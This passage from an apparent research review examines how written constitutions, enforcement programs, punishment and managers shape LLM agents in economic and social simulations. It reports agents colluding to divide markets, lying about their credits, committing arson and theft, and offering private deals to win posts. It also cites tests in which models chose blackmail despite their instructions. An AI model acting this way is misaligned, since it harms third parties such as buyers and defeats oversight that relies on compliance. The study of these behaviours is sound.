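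Post-training does not always make models less cooperative. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that base models in the Qwen 2.5 family contributed less to a public good than the instruction-tuned versions, both at the start and later. The models' contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds, while people's typically decline. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet they didn't defect when the instructions announced the last round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a way of playing that suits the general type of game instead of working out what the particular game rewards. If so, some of the cooperation in runs without governance comes from habits the agents had before the run began.

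### Learners that have read nothing

Reinforcement learners trained without any human text offer a comparison. They see only coloured pixels and learn by trial and error which actions earn points. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) used them in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* to study why societies have so many rules that seem pointless.

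In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats it, and from then on every berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it hard for the agent to tell which berry did the damage. Agents can also zap one another, in which case the attacker loses 20 points and the target loses 35.

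Some groups had no taboo, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some had that taboo plus one on a harmless berry. When an agent ate a forbidden berry, the other agents saw it change colour, and any agent that zapped it gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first stopped zapping innocent agents, then got better at zapping offenders, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry. The pointless taboo helped them avoid the poison, apparently because it gave them more practice at punishing, a skill that applies to any rule. But it raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training, perhaps because enforcing a useless rule also loses points, since each justified zap reduces the group's total by 20. Even so, people who copy a whole practice may benefit from its useless rules.

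In that experiment, the researchers decided which berries were taboo. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents determine the norm. In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies. Half the agents get double points from red berries and half from green. All the agents would gain from settling on a single colour, but the two groups prefer different ones, and each agent would rather eat than plant.

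Every agent had access to a record of all the group's sanctions and learned from it to predict what the group would punish. The designers also rewarded each agent for punishing in line with that prediction and penalised it for punishing against it. In 20 runs of the berry game, these agents earned more on average than ordinary learners, and one colour came to occupy more than half the field. They also earned more in 10 runs of another game, where they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

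They punished at least as much as the ordinary learners did, so the improvement came from what they punished. But the process magnified accidents. If a group happened to plant blue berries early and punish those who didn't plant, it could settle on blue, which nobody preferred. In the pollution game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record.

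So even agents that have read nothing started with some institutions. Köster and colleagues supplied a way of marking offenders, much like the classification institution in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, and a bounty for punishing them. Vinitsky and colleagues supplied a public record and a motive to punish as the group does. Both designs avoid second-order free riding by rewarding the punishers. The experiments show that agents can learn to enforce a norm, and even settle on one, without human culture, but not that they would do so if punishing only lowered their own rewards.

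### Rules built into the environment

An environment also has rules that its designer may not think of as an institution. GovSim, for example, shows every fisher what the others caught. Real fishing communities have to organise and pay for this kind of monitoring.

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much such background rules can matter by changing only the rules of exchange in a market and keeping the agents, values and costs the same. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once per period. If the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, their total gain is 260 − 140 = 120, the highest possible. The results are averages over four models, each playing ten markets of five periods under every set of rules.

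| Market | How agents trade | Share of possible gains | Trades per period (ideal: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed offers, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept an open offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | Sellers set prices, and buyers choose one or pass | 66.5% | 1.52 |
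| Posted bids | Buyers set prices, and sellers choose one or pass | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each make one proposal, and trade if the proposals overlap | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The rules also affected who gained. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers set the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers set them. In both cases, the agents who set the prices were too generous to the other side. An observer who saw only one of these markets might conclude that the models favour buyers, or that they favour sellers.

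Some of the differences have little to do with how well the agents bargain. Random pairing often matches a buyer with a seller whose costs are too high. Even if every pair that could gain from trading did so, they would achieve only about 84% of the possible gains on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that limit with 81.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33.2%. In the continuous double auction, Claude did better, with 81.4% to Gemini's 35.2%.

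These figures come from one small market and from models that are no longer current, so they probably won't carry over exactly. But the experiment makes it hard to treat any environment as neutral. A researcher who compares a court with no court has also chosen who can talk to whom, who moves first and what everyone can see, and different choices might change the result.

### When agents recognise the experiment

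Models have also read about the experiments themselves. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers. The reviewers gave the instructions from these simulations to six recent models and asked what each study was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases overall. The rate was about 91% for public goods and common-pool resource games, about 63% for studies of how norms and institutions emerge, and 25% for open-ended societies.

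The same six models classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents towards the result. That figure is less reliable because the models' classifications agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, and the models tended to flag even harmless descriptions of an agent's personality.

The reviewers also reran five experiments with changes intended to remove such problems. In a simulation of fake news, the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another experiment, agents had seemed to form friendships and enmities as a well-known theory predicts, but the share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom. Herd behaviour also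 weakened, and messages passed along a chain became distorted faster when agents were no longer asked to be accurate. In the fifth experiment, a few agents in a growing network still ended up with very many friends.

None of the five was a social dilemma, so the reruns do not show that cooperation on the lake is an artefact. The review is also aimed at claims about human society and exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. For someone who plans to deploy agents, the worry is instead that if agents cooperate on the lake because they recognise a textbook fishery, they may not cooperate when the shared resource is a company's computing budget.

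How much it matters that a model recognizes a game depends on whether its training data contains the solution. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this problem for the naming game, in which agents came to use the same letter. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same move as the best response to a match. The agents might therefore be reproducing text about conventions from their training data.

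Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend their experiment. The models they questioned all assumed that they were playing against a single partner. If agents stuck with whatever first worked with one partner, different pairs would hold on to different letters and the group would never agree. Recognising the game also doesn't reveal which letter should win. And if the models were only following the textbook strategy, they would keep a letter once the group had agreed on it, but a small committed minority could get them to abandon it. Their defence is good for the naming game but weaker for the lake, because any account of the tragedy of the commons explains what the fishers should do. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that data leakage may rule out some tests. When they asked models about the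 ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split, most answered that they had based their choices on the existing literature.

Hiding the purpose of a study would help. Using models trained only on old texts might also help, and *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests this as a way to keep modern experiments out of the training data. But those texts would still describe kings, courts and contracts.

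### What a seeding experiment measures

Comparing groups with and without an institution is still informative if both groups use the same model in the same environment. But the comparison measures what the institution adds to what those agents already have. Suppose a designer gives Rehm's fishers a limit of 10 tons each. GPT-5.4 Mini agents already took less than that, so the limit would probably change nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups overfished, and the same limit might save their lake. If the designer tested only GPT-5.4 Mini, the limit would look useless.

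The starting point can also shift when a developer updates a model. Liu and colleagues followed one model through seven stages of training and found that a late stage made it more cooperative again, although a longer history still reduced cooperation more than in the base model. Different models also behaved differently without an institution, as in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, and they can do so under the same constitution. Anyone who changes the model should therefore rerun the groups with and without the institution, because the old baseline may no longer apply.

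## Is a written constitution enough?

A written constitution is the easiest institution to give a group of agents. Each agent reads the same rules in its instructions, and nothing else about its situation changes. Testing the effect of the text requires comparing groups without rules, groups with only the text, and groups in which breaking the rules has consequences. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with models that ran competing firms. Enforcement had a large effect, but the text alone made hardly any difference overall. Written rules worked much better in some other experiments, so this result needs an explanation.

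### A market where collusion pays

The firms compete in a Cournot market, named after the French economist who described it in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms make the same two products, A and B. If Q is the total output of a product, its price is

P = α − Q/β,

where α is the price at which nobody buys any and β determines how slowly the price falls. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took the setting from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which used α = 100 and β = 2. A firm can make at most 100 units a round. Firm 1 makes A for $40 and B for $50, and in this example Firm 2 has the opposite costs.

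If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, its best output is 60 units, the price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800. Buyers pay more for fewer units. A firm could earn another $200 in a single round by also making 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival would notice and could retaliate. The designer wants the agents on the lake to cooperate, but wants the firms in this market to stop cooperating because they do it at the buyers' expense.

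In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the agents acted as firms that could not talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits and kept notes from round to round. They soon divided the market, although nobody had told them to.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score each run with two measures. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if they sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their mean, which is 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 if the firm makes only one product. The researchers compare both with their values under competition and give the run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the example, dividing the market raises concentration from 0.54 to 1 and specialisation from 0.27 to 1, which is enough for tier 4.

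### The graph, the Oracle and the Controller

Some of the firms played without any rules. Others had a constitution in their instructions that prohibited coordinated output, market division and artificial shortages, and included a notice that somebody might monitor their decisions. For the rest, the researchers built an institution around what they call a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and every permitted move between them.

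| Standing | What it means for the firm | How the firm can return to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | No penalty | It is already in good standing |
| Warning | A public notice, at no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | A loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | It stops dividing the market, or spends a credit earned by doing so |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | The period ends without new evidence |
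| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

Each round starts with a notice in both firms' instructions. It lists the kinds of behaviour being monitored, each firm's standing, any penalties so far and how to recover. The firms then choose their quantities.

A program called the Oracle, which does not use a language model, checks the public record for four warning signs: firms that change output in the same direction at once, outputs that stay too similar for too long, high concentration and high specialisation. If a sign crosses its fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case, and rules in the public file match the case to a move in the graph, such as from Warning to Fined.

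A second program, the Controller, checks whether the graph permits this move from the firm's current standing. If it does, the Controller applies the penalty and records the case in a log that can be added to but not changed. Neither program alters the quantities a firm chooses, except during a suspension.

The aim is to make collusion a bad investment. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, this happens if

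p × S ≥ π_C − π_N,

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the loss the firm can then expect, and π_C and π_N are its profits per round from colluding and competing. In the example, the right-hand side is about $356. The lowest fine takes 35% of $1,800, or $630, so it deters a firm that expects it in at least 56% of rounds. If the fine is 75%, a chance of 26% is enough.

### Ninety runs of each kind

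The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, either in pairs of the same model or in mixed pairs. Each figure for a pair in the table is the average tier over 15 runs.

| Pair of firms | No rules | Constitution only | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Grok | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT and GPT | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini and Gemini | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
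| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44.4% of those with the constitution and 5.6% of those with enforcement. Enforcement lowered the average collusion tier for every pair. The constitution had no reliable effect overall. With it, Grok pairs colluded less and GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more, although with 15 runs each some of this could be luck.

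Reading about the fines was not the only reason the firms behaved well. Across the 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted against at least one firm in all but nine runs. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round.

Hadfield and Weingast's theory helps explain why the constitution had so little effect. In their model, a public ruling deters cheating because the buyers who hear it have a reason to join a boycott. In this market, the only agents who read the constitution were the two firms that gained from breaking it, and the buyers were represented by a formula. The constitution also asked each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, so a firm could read it as supporting whatever was most profitable.

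In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that capable models may come to treat written rules as non-binding whenever the rules get in the way of a goal. They cite tests in which models chose blackmail while acknowledging that it violated their instructions, and conclude that designers should change agents' incentives instead of relying on written rules. The market experiment fits this view, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the firms tried to obey two conflicting instructions and prioritized profit.

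The comparison probably exaggerates how much better enforcement works than a written constitution. Firms under enforcement received a count of their clean rounds and advice to diversify across products every round, while firms under the constitution had only a fixed text. Part of the improvement could come from this coaching, and a group that received the same notices without the fines would have shown how much. Before the main runs, the researchers also tried several versions of the enforcement institution and kept the best one, but they used only one version of the constitution.

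Another problem is that the tiers measure concentration and specialisation, which the Oracle also monitors. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of both products. The price of each is still $70 and each firm earns $1,500, more than it would earn by competing. Yet the run would count as tier 0 because the firms have equal shares and do not specialise. The Oracle might flag them because their outputs stay too similar, but the final score would miss the collusion. Total profits fell by about a sixth under enforcement, which suggests that the firms lost some of the gains from colluding, though the fines may account for part of the drop.

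### A parliament with better principles

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) reports a much larger effect of written rules. Its simulated country has 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media outlet and a mediator. Over ten legislative sessions, they face a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth. Most of the agents run on DeepSeek-R1 and have detailed life stories that include traumas, fears and hidden agendas.

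One version of the country has a minimal charter, with basic rules and weak enforcement. Another has a charter of principles, such as including minorities in decisions and putting public welfare first, written into the instructions for the legislators and the prime minister. Srinivasan and Patapati named this charter after Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for training models, but their charter involves no training. A further version adds a mediator, running on GPT-4o, that sums up the arguments and proposes compromises.

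| | Minimal charter | Charter of principles | Principles and a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The Power-Preservation Index is meant to measure how far agents put their own power above the public good. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, such as suppressing the opposition or abusing emergency powers, and weights each match by its severity. Under the minimal charter, for example, one legislator threatened to cut projects in colleagues' districts unless they passed a bill.

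An agent can lower this score by choosing its words more carefully. A legislator whose instructions mention minority participation will probably talk about it, and may still vote to exclude the minority. The index also covers the text of bills, which are closer to acts than speeches are. It includes the number of policies enacted too, which is not a measure of language, but a parliament that passes more bills is not necessarily less corrupt.

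Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that their averages come from only a few random seeds. The three versions in the table also don't include a country with the minimal charter and a mediator, so we can't tell whether the mediator would do as well without the principles.

### Is it a matter of speech and conduct?

The two studies would be compatible if a text easily changes how agents talk but not what they do when breaking the rules is profitable. In the example, dividing the market earned each firm hundreds of dollars a round. The legislators had ambitions in their life stories, but they lost no income by talking about the public good.

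Other market experiments can test this explanation because they measure conduct in a game where collusion is profitable. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers set prices for 300 periods. Garra's collusion index is 0 if the sellers charge the competitive price and 1 if they charge the monopoly price. Garra told some sellers not to do anything that undermines profitability. Garra told others that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales, and that they could try risky or aggressive prices.

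| Intervention | Index, instructions to protect profitability | Index, instructions that mention lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| A warning that somebody monitors the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| A penalty for staying above the competitive price | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The sellers never learned the formula and saw only lower profits, and their written plans contained no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. A payoff change can therefore work without coaching, which supports Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' interpretation of their result. Among the profit-minded sellers, the warning had about two thirds of the penalty's effect. The exact ratio is unreliable with only seven runs per cell, but the warning clearly had some effect.

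In Garra's experiment, the sellers' original instructions had a larger effect than any other text. Changing a sentence or two about how to pursue profit moved the index from 0.57 to −0.17, more than the warning did. A designer may therefore achieve more by changing an instruction to protect profits at all costs than by leaving it in place and adding a constitution.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger counterexample. Pairs of patient sellers running on GPT-5-mini charged 57% more than the competitive price. When instructed to avoid collusion, without being told how, they charged 29% less than the competitive price, even though nothing enforced the instruction. Their prices were then barely above cost, so they gave up nearly all their profit to comply. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition only five times, but the difference is very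 large.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that, at the other extreme, a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90 in response to a similar instruction, close to the monopoly price of 1.93. Its profits fell, so it probably did not understand what avoiding collusion required.

The difference between speech and conduct therefore doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Text alone can change conduct even where breaking the rule is profitable, if the model interprets the rule correctly and puts it ahead of profit. GPT-5 Mini followed its constitution as a seller but not as a producer in the Cournot market. This may be because the producers' constitution also told them to maximise profit. It may also be because a seller can comply by charging less, whereas a producer has to make more of the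 product that costs it more, and the constitution didn't specify how much specialisation was too much. The two games differ in other ways too, so these explanations are only guesses.

### Five towns with the same constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) followed five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents with the same roles, tools, resources and rules. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth combined all four. The agents earned credits, spent them on energy and died if their energy ran out. They could also write, vote, make friends, punch each other, steal credits and set buildings on fire.

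Each town started with a constitution of five articles. They allow amendments supported by at least 70% of all agents, make civic participation compulsory, tie an agent's standing to contributions that others can verify, hold agents responsible for what they did under earlier names, and describe how to earn credits. The bans on violence, theft and arson are in the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions, not in the constitution.

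The bans were also weak. The passage telling agents that violence was criminal also listed punching as a way to restore their influence, one of their basic needs. The description of the arson tool called arson an extreme criminal act, for use only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent's role was to manufacture conflict. Akkil and colleagues describe no automatic penalty for any crime. Victims and bystanders learned who had committed a theft, but it was up to the agents to file complaints or vote for sanctions.

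The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, an account that the company behind the experiment published in May 2026.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive after 15 days | Articles the agents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

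The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and all died within a week. They also never cast a vote, although the constitution made taking part compulsory.

These figures come from one run of each town. Emergence AI ran each town several times and found the same general pattern with different numbers, but it makes no causal claims about the models. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, since a breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352. Still, the gap between 0 and 683 is far too large for a counting problem to explain. The experiment shows that the same text allowed very different outcomes, but it can't show what the text added because no town went without it.

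The Claude town had the most proven deception, even though its agents kept adding written rules. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and one early law required that public research claims be testable. Akkil and colleagues found 18 messages in which agents claimed to have no credits, and usually asked for some, while the town's ledger showed that they had credits left. Agents often sent the same claim to several others, so there were far fewer separate lies than messages. This is another difficulty for the idea that rules improve speech more easily than conduct, because agents in this town stood to gain from breaking the rules in what they said.

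The mixed town had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Two of its three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the breakdown. Flora burned down buildings throughout the run, including Kade's home and the shared library, twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. In the Claude town, Kade had broken no rules.

Only one episode of retaliation by one agent supports Emergence AI's conclusion that peaceful agents can pick up coercive behaviour from their neighbours, though the conclusion may be true. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the same town, committed no violations, and the two agents together took 8,168 actions. The Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. About 4.6% of their actions were violations when they lived among themselves, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town, although they held only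 three of the ten roles there. Testing a model under a constitution only with copies of itself doesn't show how it will behave under the same constitution with other models.

### What text can do by itself

A written constitution works best when it gives agents information they lack and would want. In GovSim, groups that knew how much fish they could safely take lasted longer, although nobody enforced a limit. A written rule should also work well for a convention such as keeping to the right, because no agent gains by breaking it once the others follow it.

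A written rule can still work on some models when agents gain from breaking it, as it did on Keppo and colleagues' sellers. Its designer can make this more likely by stating what an agent should do when the rule conflicts with its goal. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses a search process to find rules and gives each one an explicit priority, so that agents know which to follow when several apply. A designer could similarly rank a rule above the agent's goal, but has to measure the effect on the agents' behavior, using the model and task they will actually have.

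A written constitution cannot enforce itself, however it is worded. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents wrote a rule about minimum contributions as if it would be enforced automatically, but nothing enforced it, and each agent decided for itself whether to comply. An agent that reads about monitoring but finds that violations have no consequences may learn to ignore the warning, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

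Software can make some rules impossible to break. In Emergence World, agents may vote only at the town hall, and the software rejects votes cast anywhere else. Its designers could have blocked theft in the same way, but they wanted to see what the agents would do. Market division is harder to block because every step is a legal decision about how much to produce. It is visible only as a pattern over several rounds, after the firms have already gained from it, so the designer needs a way to detect the pattern and take the gains away.

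## Do punishment and courts work on AI agents as they do on people?

In the Cournot market, a program detected collusion and fined the firms, and collusion fell with every pair of models Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested. People often have no such program, so they punish offenders at their own expense or leave punishment to a manager or a court. Language-model agents respond to these arrangements less predictably than people do. Some groups cooperate fully once a manager can punish them, while in others the agents that contribute most also receive the most punishment.

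### Agents that can punish each other

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the two-community experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach for seven agents and 15 rounds. The agents choose a community every round, and the payoffs are the same as in the original. Contributions grow by 60%, and each token spent on punishment removes 3 from the punished agent. If nobody punishes, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens when all contribute everything and 40 when nobody contributes. The agents can't talk, and their labels change every round, so they can't target an agent for what it did in an earlier round.

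If all seven agents join the same community, one that contributes nothing keeps its 20 tokens but gets about 4.6 fewer from the pot, for a net gain of about 15.4. The other six could cancel that gain by spending one punishment token each.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices in favour of sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
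| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, contributed less than the other four models. Agents running o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of their decisions, which agents running the other four models never did. One o1-mini agent explained that nothing enforced cooperation in the community without sanctions, so giving nothing would maximise its payoff.

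o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned at greater length, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning makes agents selfish. That evidence is weak too, because the high-effort setting and o1-preview had only one run each, while the others had five. A better test would use one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, by 1.66 to 1, but every model preferred rewards. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, and if agents reward everybody, a free rider loses nothing. Punishment can deter free riding, but each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The high-effort o3-mini agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round, yet they ended with 37, less than if they had all done nothing. Only punishment destroys tokens in the game, so it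 must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round.

This experiment can't show whether sanctions raised contributions. Nearly all the Llama agents chose the sanctioning community and then hardly punished anyone, so they might have contributed just as much without sanctions.

### When punishment lowers contributions

Teo ran the same models with and without punishment, in groups of four that played for ten rounds. The payoffs are the same as in the four-player token game. In the punishment version, each agent can assign up to 10 points to each of the others. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, this option raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. It lowered contributions among Qwen 2.5 models of every size.

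| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | No clear pattern |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | No clear pattern |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | Low contributors |

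The agents had less room for improvement than people, who were contributing almost nothing by the end. But the largest model's contribution could have risen by 12 tokens, and it fell by half a token.

Teo tested whether the penalty's name caused the drop in contributions by calling the same penalty a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. Harsher names did not lower contributions, and "punishment" produced the highest final contributions at three of the four sizes tested. Teo concludes that the economic cost of sanctioning caused the drop.

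Teo reached this conclusion by elimination, without varying the cost of punishing. A direct test would be to lower that cost and see whether contributions recover. The penalty's name also mattered more than the conclusion suggests. The 14-billion-parameter agents gave 10.7 tokens when the penalty was called "punishment" and 5.9 when it was called "points", a larger difference than the one Teo set out to explain.

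The choice of targets may explain part of the drop. A defector in this game gains 12 tokens, so punishment makes contributing worthwhile only if

(tokens a defector loses to punishment) − (tokens a contributor loses to punishment) > 12.

At three of the six sizes, the left-hand side was probably negative, because agents that contributed more were punished more. An agent that noticed this would learn to give less. But the 3-billion-parameter agents had the largest drop and showed no such pattern, so poor targeting can't be the whole explanation either.

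Some people also punish high contributors, often in revenge for being punished themselves. Revenge doesn't seem to explain the agents' behaviour, because the punishment they received in one round hardly predicted the punishment they gave in the next. Teo treats the finding about whom the agents punished as tentative, since it changed with model size and what the penalty was called. The models are also small and old.

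### Agreeing first

Teo's agents could not discuss what deserved punishment. In 1992 Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested people who shared a resource and could make agreements, punish each other, or do both. People did best with both. Agreements alone also helped, but punishment alone gained people little after its costs. Dante (2025), in *Behavior in Silico*, rebuilt this experiment with language-model agents and reports the same central results.

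Other agents have also done well with communication alone. Seyedin and colleagues measured how often agents on six models contributed anything to a public good. The average rose from 59% without communication to 92% with public messages. With private messages alone, it reached only 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 55.5% to 31.5%. Public promises probably help because everyone then knows what the others expect. But communication doesn't solve the problem for every model, since Qwen Plus broke about a third of its public promises.

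Agents can also vote on whom to punish. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a group that manages a shared resource faces an adversarial outsider. Social pressure generally fails to prevent collapse, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider just by talking to it. If a majority votes to sanction an agent, that agent's catch immediately goes back into the pool. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well. Immediate restitution repairs the damage even if the offender never changes its behaviour, which makes it a good choice for agents that respond poorly to punishment.

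### Managers and elections

Having a single manager avoids disagreement about whom to punish. In the game that Seyedin and colleagues designed, five agents each receive 20 tokens a round, and whatever they contribute to a shared pot grows by 60%. The manager sees every contribution, while the others see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from the agent being punished or gives 3 to the agent being rewarded.

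An agent that contributes nothing gains 13.6 tokens, so the manager needs 5 punishment tokens to make that a bad choice. The manager has enough to punish two such agents this heavily at once, but not three. The threat can still work on a larger group if each agent expects to be one of the two punished.

The clearest evidence that managers help comes from mixed groups, which each combined five of the six models and let agents talk with or without a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed something in at least 99% of decisions, and average contributions ranged from 14.85 to 19.85 tokens. Without one, the share of decisions in which agents contributed fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the mix that excluded it. When Qwen and Grok were both present, their contributions drifted towards zero by the last round. However,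 four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating almost all the time without a manager. Enforcement therefore seems to matter most when a group has more than one likely free rider.

Keeping punishment visible also helped. When Seyedin and colleagues made punishment anonymous, most models broke more promises, although GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0% to 2.4%. DeepSeek V3 stayed honest either way.

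Elections every five rounds rarely removed a manager. Groups that ran on a single model never replaced theirs in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so 8.3% of the time. Voters have no reason to replace a manager who does the job well, so low turnover isn't necessarily a failure. But fixed managers produced more cooperation than elected ones, so the elections had no obvious benefit. Paying the manager 5 tokens a round made matters worse, as Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents, which had not offered private deals before, began offering them to win or keep the job. Only GPT-4o agents never offered such deals.

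Hard limits may control a powerful agent better than elections. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons (2026)* lets one of four agents see what the others take from a shared pool before it takes its own share. Without a cap on that share, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B emptied the pool within 2 to 4 rounds. When the privileged agent could take no more than anyone else, GPT-5's pool lasted all 12 rounds and Llama's lasted more than three times as long.

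### A case goes to court

A court adds written law and a procedure for deciding who broke it. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a town with one company and three workers for four months. The company tries to maximise its profit, and its instructions permit illegal acts if the reward seems worth the risk. The workers try to improve their welfare, an index of wages, cash, working hours and the company's spending on safety. The same model, DeepSeek-Chat, plays the company, the workers and every official.

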